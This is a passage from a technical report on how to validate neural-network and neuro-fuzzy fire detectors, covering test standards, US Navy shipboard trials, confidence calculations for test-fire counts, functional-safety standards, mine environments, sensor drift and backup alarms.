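Part 7 also tests detectors against damp, vibration and electrical interference, but not against steam or cooking fumes. BRE (2018) developed its own false-alarm tests for a study of multi-sensor detectors. The seventh edition of UL 268, the US standard for smoke detectors in alarm systems, added a nuisance test. The detector must not sound before smoke from hamburgers cooking under a grill blocks 1.5% of the light per foot (about 5% per metre). The edition also added two polyurethane foam fires to the older tests. The detector must sound before the smoke blocks 5% of the light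 per foot if the foam is flaming, or 12% if it is smouldering. Passing the hamburger test is little evidence of how a detector will respond to steam from showers or fumes from welding.

Neither standard requires a fire expert to read the decision rules and judge whether they make sense. EN 54-7 does require manufacturers of software-controlled detectors to give the laboratory a description of the software design, including its main program flow. Siebel may have been referring to this requirement in 2001 when he said that European test authorities insisted on understanding the main design rules. But the laboratory uses the description to check compliance with the standard, so an approval mark on a neuro-fuzzy detector is not evidence that an expert reviewed its rules.

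### The US Navy's neural-network detector

The US Naval Research Laboratory's fire detector, the one tested on 27 small fires, has no readable rules, so the evidence for it comes from test fires. It uses a probabilistic neural network, which stores every training example. For each new reading, the network adds up the reading's closeness to all the stored fires and, separately, to all the stored harmless cases, giving the nearest examples the most weight. It then turns the two totals into a probability of fire. Training adjusts only one number, which sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance.

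Shaffer, Rose-Pehrsson and colleagues (2000), in *Development of an Early Warning Multi-criteria Fire Detection System*, used recordings of 82 fires and 38 nuisance sources from a laboratory fire chamber. They cross-validated the network by leaving out one stored reading at a time and having the network classify it. They also replayed each whole recording as if the detector were running live, and counted any alarm during a nuisance source as a failure. The table compares one version of the network with a commercial photoelectric detector at two settings, the first being the minimum alarm level in UL 268.

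| | Fires detected | Nuisance sources without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Network, cross-validation | 76 of 82 | 36 of 38 |
| Network, whole recordings | 81 of 82 | 25 of 38 |
| Photoelectric detector, 1.63% per metre | 62 of 88 | 20 of 38 |
| Photoelectric detector, 11% per metre | 34 of 88 | 31 of 38 |

The network's success rate with nuisance sources fell from 95% to 66% because a long recording gives it hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. The figure of 81 fires also overstates its performance, since the network had stored a reading from each of those fires. Developers of neuro-fuzzy detectors often report accuracy on single labelled readings, which can hide the false alarms that would occur over a long recording.

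The program that selected sensors often chose relative humidity. There is a physical reason for this, since burning produces water vapour, but all the experiments took place in one chamber, which Shaffer and colleagues warned might have affected the results. An expert who saw a rule about humidity could have asked whether it described fires or the weather on test days.

The later shipboard version had no humidity sensor. *Prototype Early Warning Fire Detection System* (Gottuk, Wright and colleagues, 2002) describes a test in early 2001 with 14 detectors in 12 compartments of the Navy's fire research ship. Each detector had the same four kinds of sensor as in the test with 27 fires. The network had 160 stored examples, and the alarm sounded when the probability of fire exceeded 0.85 at least three times in a row. The paper reports that the network correctly classified all 19 flaming fires,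 all 11 smouldering fires and 18 of 22 nuisance sources.

Their list of alarm times allows a closer comparison with the ship's ordinary detectors. These counts cover only detectors in the room where the source was:

| | Flaming fires detected (of 19) | Smouldering fires detected (of 11) | Nuisance sources without an alarm (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network detector | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Ship's ionization detectors | 19 | 5 | 7 |
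| Ship's photoelectric detectors | 18 | 10 | 18 |

The network detected far more fires than the ionization detectors but only one more than the photoelectric ones. The list also shows no alarm from the network for one smouldering fire, in which heat from welding reached cardboard boxes through the deck below them. This is hard to reconcile with the reported 100%. The difference may be explained by a hand-written logic rule for long smouldering fires, which ran alongside the network and whose conditions were met in one test.

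All four false alarms came from welding, soldering or cutting steel. Two years later, *Phase I* (Rose-Pehrsson, Owrutsky and colleagues, 2003) still reported that the system did not consistently distinguish welding and torch cutting from fires, because the by-products are similar. If the sensors return the same readings in both cases, better rules can't fix this, and the Navy would need another kind of sensor or a procedure for work with torches.

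The position of a detector also mattered. In one smouldering test, a photoelectric detector within half a metre of the network's sensors sounded about 11 minutes before the network did. In another, the network sounded first, by 28 minutes. In one equipment room, the network was slower than the ship's detectors in every fire test. Gottuk and colleagues attributed some of the differences to airflow, which a rule about smoke and CO does not include.

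### Neural flame detectors on the market

Flame detectors sense the light or infrared radiation of a fire, so they can respond before smoke reaches them. Rose-Pehrsson and colleagues describe a 1991 project for the US Air Force that trained a neural network to recognise flames in video. The network correctly classified all 23 validation cases, which were 17 fires and six harmless light sources such as sunlight and indoor lamps. But people connected with the Air Force later said that its video detection work of the early 1990s never performed well enough to be viable, partly because computers were too slow.

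Manufacturers have since put neural networks into commercial flame detectors. In *Neural nets improve flame detection*, Baliga and Antabian, both employees of the manufacturer MSA, claim that such detectors store thousands of pieces of data from hundreds of flame, gas-leak and harmless events, and can recognise a real flame even if its exact pattern is new to them. The article gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or list of test fires to support these claims.

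Certification may provide only part of the evidence reviewers need. EN 54-10, the European standard for flame detectors, uses two liquid fires, heptane and methylated spirit, at a fixed distance. A network that passes has responded to those two fuels, but the manufacturer would have to publish separate evidence to show whether it ignores sunlight flickering on water or recognises a burning plastic pipe.

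### How many fires a test needs

Suppose a detector misses each fire with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it detects all n fires in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100 or more, this chance is at most 0.99ⁿ. To support a claim that p is below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a detector with p = 0.01 would pass it at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1.

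To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1 in 100 fires, a test needs 299 fires without a miss. For 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2. The number of fires required is roughly 3 divided by the failure probability. If the detector misses one fire during the test, the 1 in 100 claim needs 473 fires in total.

By this calculation, the Navy's reported 30 fires without a miss would support a miss probability below about 9.5%. With one miss in 30, the limit rises to about 15%. The Air Force project's perfect score on 17 fires supports only a limit of about 16%. The Navy's four false alarms in 22 nuisance tests are compatible with any false-alarm rate from about 5% to 40%.

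All these limits assume that the trials are independent and drawn at random from the conditions the detector will face. The four EN 54 smoke tests do not meet this assumption. Even if they did, four fires without a miss would support only a miss probability below 53%. Testing four detectors on the same ceiling does not provide 16 independent trials, because the detectors are exposed to the same smoke in each fire.

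Repeating the standard fires does not help either. A detector could pass 3,000 smouldering-wood tests and still miss every real fire of a kind that no test fire resembles, even if such fires made up 5% of the total. Developers also know the standard fires in advance and can train on them, as Wang, Yan and Dou did. The Navy tests were better in this respect, because the researchers varied the size and position of the sources, the ventilation and the doors. But they still chose the fires themselves, and many resembled ones in the training set.

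A laboratory could get a more representative sample by drawing 299 cases at random from a fire service's investigation records, reconstructing each fire, and testing the detector in it. This would be expensive, and the records omit fires that went out before anyone called for help.

### What expert approval could add

Expert review could, in principle, reduce the number of test fires needed. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes a belief about the miss probability before the test, and the test results then update that belief. One convenient family of priors is equivalent to assuming that the detector has already passed some number of imaginary fires. If expert approval counted as 200 of these, the detector would need to pass only 99 real fires without a miss to reach the 299.

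The figure of 200 fires is hard to justify. An expert who approves four rules has judged them plausible, and that judgment does not translate into a number of fires. The value of the approval depends on how much more often experts approve sound rule bases than faulty ones, and there is little evidence on reviewers' error rates.

Suppose half of all rule bases have a serious fault, and two reviewers working independently both approve a sound rule base 80% of the time. If each overlooks the fault with probability 0.4, both approve a faulty rule base 16% of the time, and their joint approval lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.80), or about 17%. But nobody knows beforehand whether a fault lies in a blind spot the reviewers share. If it does, and each overlooks it with probability 0.85, both approve 72% of the time, and their approval lowers the chance of a fault only to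 about 47%.

The tests may also miss the same fires as the review. If the same fire engineers approve the rules and choose the test fires, neither the review nor the tests will cover a fire they never think of. It is safer for a developer to use experts to choose more varied test fires than to run fewer test fires because experts approved the rules.

### What the functional-safety standards say

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly, such as an alarm sounding when there is a fire. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that people need only occasionally, each level sets a limit on the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. The last column gives the result of the calculation above for each limit.

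| Level | Failure probability on demand must be below | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The standard's limits apply to random hardware failures, such as a broken component. A wrong rule is a systematic fault because it produces the same wrong answer every time the same reading occurs. The standard deals with such faults mainly by recommending development techniques. A detector can therefore have a SIL certificate even if nobody has measured what share of real fires it detects. This caveat applies to Baliga and Antabian's advice that engineers choose SIL-rated detectors.

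IEC 61508 has no rule allowing neural networks only at the lowest safety integrity level (SIL), although the York group described it that way. Part 3 of the second edition, from 2010, lists artificial intelligence for fault correction among its techniques for software architecture. The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. The entry covers software that corrects faults in a running system, which is a different task from recognising a fire. A developer may also use a technique that is not recommended by giving reasons that the safety assessor accepts. The York description is still a reasonable prediction of how a cautious assessor would react.

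A newer document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, addresses learned components directly. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. The document also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that other parts of the system prevent from influencing them. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

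ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply requirements, but it was still a draft in 2025, so a developer should check its status before citing it. The example detector's arithmetic arguably belongs in Class I, because engineers can specify and test it like any other formula. The eight trained numbers are harder to place, since their only justification is the recordings.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), also says that AI methods differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers need alternative safety arguments. It gives two reasons that apply to neuro-fuzzy detectors to different degrees. One is that an AI system's decisions may be difficult to explain, which readable rules can partly solve. The other is that an algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data, and readable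 rules help with that only if someone recognises the imperfection. The guidance also recommends version control for data and algorithms as well as software, and using a system only in settings where it has been validated.

The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also asked about risks and controls when it gathered its roughly 250 cases of industrial AI. The cases in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) came partly from HSE staff and partly from an anonymous survey distributed mainly on LinkedIn. The survey respondents were not a random sample, so the figures don't show how common any practice is. The reported risks include over-reliance on AI safety systems and the loss of workers' skills. Loss of skills would also affect expert review, because a company that stops training people to recognise a hazard will eventually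 have nobody who can judge the rules. Examples of controls are human oversight, continuous checks on data quality and a parallel safety system.

### What mines add to the laboratory

Coal mines are a hard test for fire detectors because normal work there produces many of the same signs as a fire. *Fire Fighting and Prevention Highlights*, from the US occupational safety research institute NIOSH, explains that mine fire sensors respond to CO and smoke particles from diesel exhaust just as they do to those from a fire. It adds that battery charging gives off hydrogen, which can interfere with CO sensors.

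The example detector would give false alarms for both. A passing diesel engine that raises smoke to 4 and CO to 45 ppm produces a score of 0.556, which is enough to sound the alarm. In a charging station with clear air, hydrogen that makes the CO sensor show 55 ppm produces a score of 0.525, which also sounds it. A fire engineer would still approve the rules behind these alarms, because smoke with CO does suggest a fire. The error is in applying them where engines and batteries produce the same readings.

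Tomlinson's *Stamping out nuisance fire alarms* notes that miners can learn to ignore repeated false alarms. It also reports that John Edwards, a NIOSH physicist, recommended using several kinds of sensor together.

Researchers have tested detectors underground for this reason. *Fire Detection in Underground Coal Mines* (Hunneyball and Jobling, 2007) covers how sensors respond to diesel fumes combined with coal and conveyor-belt fires. This is a better test than exhaust or fire alone, because a detector that has learned to ignore diesel may also ignore a fire that starts while an engine is running. HSE's *Mine fire detector* describes trials, sponsored by the regulator and UK Coal, of four commercial detectors in the laboratory and in mine roadways above and below ground. None was designed for coal mines, so the trials also examined how detectors perform in surroundings their developers did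 not plan for.

According to International Coal News, the US industry pursued better smoke sensors and, at the same time, multi-sensor systems with neural networks. One of the new smoke sensors compared an ionization signal with an optical one. Ionization sensors respond more strongly to small particles, like those in diesel exhaust, and optical sensors to large ones, like dust, so the ratio of the signals helps identify the source. An expert can check this principle without training data and can also see its limit. Flaming fires produce small particles too, so a rule that attributes all small particles to diesel exhaust would miss these fires.

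A detector's behavior changes as its sensors age, even if its rules stay the same. If the CO sensor in the example loses 40% of its sensitivity, it shows 30 ppm when the air contains 50. With smoke at 5, the score falls from 0.731 to 0.394, and the detector no longer sounds. Dust in the smoke sensor has the opposite effect. If the dust adds 3 to every smoke reading, the detector sounds at about 47 ppm of CO in smoke-free air instead of 53.

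Many detectors correct for such drift by subtracting a slowly updated background level. This can also subtract the signal from a slow smouldering fire, so EN 54-7 limits how much the correction may reduce sensitivity to slowly developing fires. A reviewer who reads only the fuzzy rules will not see this correction, because the detector corrects the readings before applying the rules.

### Monitoring and review after retraining

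A detector in service should record its readings, the firing strength of each rule, the score and the version of the rule base. An engineer can then see which rule caused a false alarm and whether a sensor has drifted. Missed fires are harder to find because the detector raises no alarm, so someone has to retrieve the recording after every known fire, including fires that people put out themselves.

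Field experience accumulates slowly. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 detectors in use and each faces a fire once in 100 years. That makes 100 fires a year, so even if the detectors miss none, it takes about three years to reach 299, and only if the manufacturer hears about every fire. False alarms are far more frequent than fires, so if the manufacturer retrains on data recorded during alarms, most examples will be harmless and training will tend to lower the scores.

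Retraining also creates a new detector, and the old test results do not automatically apply to it. Gottuk and colleagues, for example, reduced the Navy network's 160 stored examples to 76 by averaging similar ones, and reported the same overall performance. But two versions with the same overall performance can miss different fires, so a developer should compare their results fire by fire.

Some of a fuzzy rule base's old test results can remain valid after retraining. The output is an average of the scores, so if retraining leaves the membership functions unchanged and changes no score by more than 0.02, no output can change by more than 0.02. Every recorded fire that reached 0.52 or more will still set off the alarm. The developer then only has to rerun the remaining recorded fires, and experts can concentrate on the rules that changed. If the membership functions also changed, the whole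 review has to be repeated, because "high" may no longer mean the same thing.

### A separate threshold alarm

The simplest protection against wrong rules is a second alarm that does not use them. For the example detector, this could be an ordinary smoke alarm that sounds at a smoke reading of 8, whatever the CO level. It would not sound in the steamy bathroom, where the smoke reading is 7. In the armchair fire, it would sound once the reading reached 8. That warning would come late, but the learned detector alone would give none until CO passed 31 ppm.

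The Navy's alarm times show roughly how combining the network with a conventional detector would affect missed fires and false alarms. If the ship had sounded an alarm whenever either the network or the ship's photoelectric detector in the same room did, it would have detected all 30 fires, but false alarms would have risen from four to six of the 22 nuisance sources. Requiring both to agree would have reduced the false alarms to two but missed three fires. The first arrangement is clearly better for a bedroom. Requiring agreement may be safer for a system that floods a room with gas to put out a fire, if people get a separate warning.

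A backup alarm helps most when it fails for different reasons than the learned detector. If the learned detector misses 5% of fires and the backup misses 20%, together they miss 1%, provided their failures are independent. But if the backup misses 60% of the fires that the learned detector misses, 3% go undetected. A smoke threshold adds nothing when alcohol is burning, but a heat threshold might.

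The backup also needs its own sensor, power supply and sounder. If both alarms share a sensor, a single blocked inlet silences both. Because a backup rarely sounds first, its owner has to test it separately, or it may stop working years before anyone notices.
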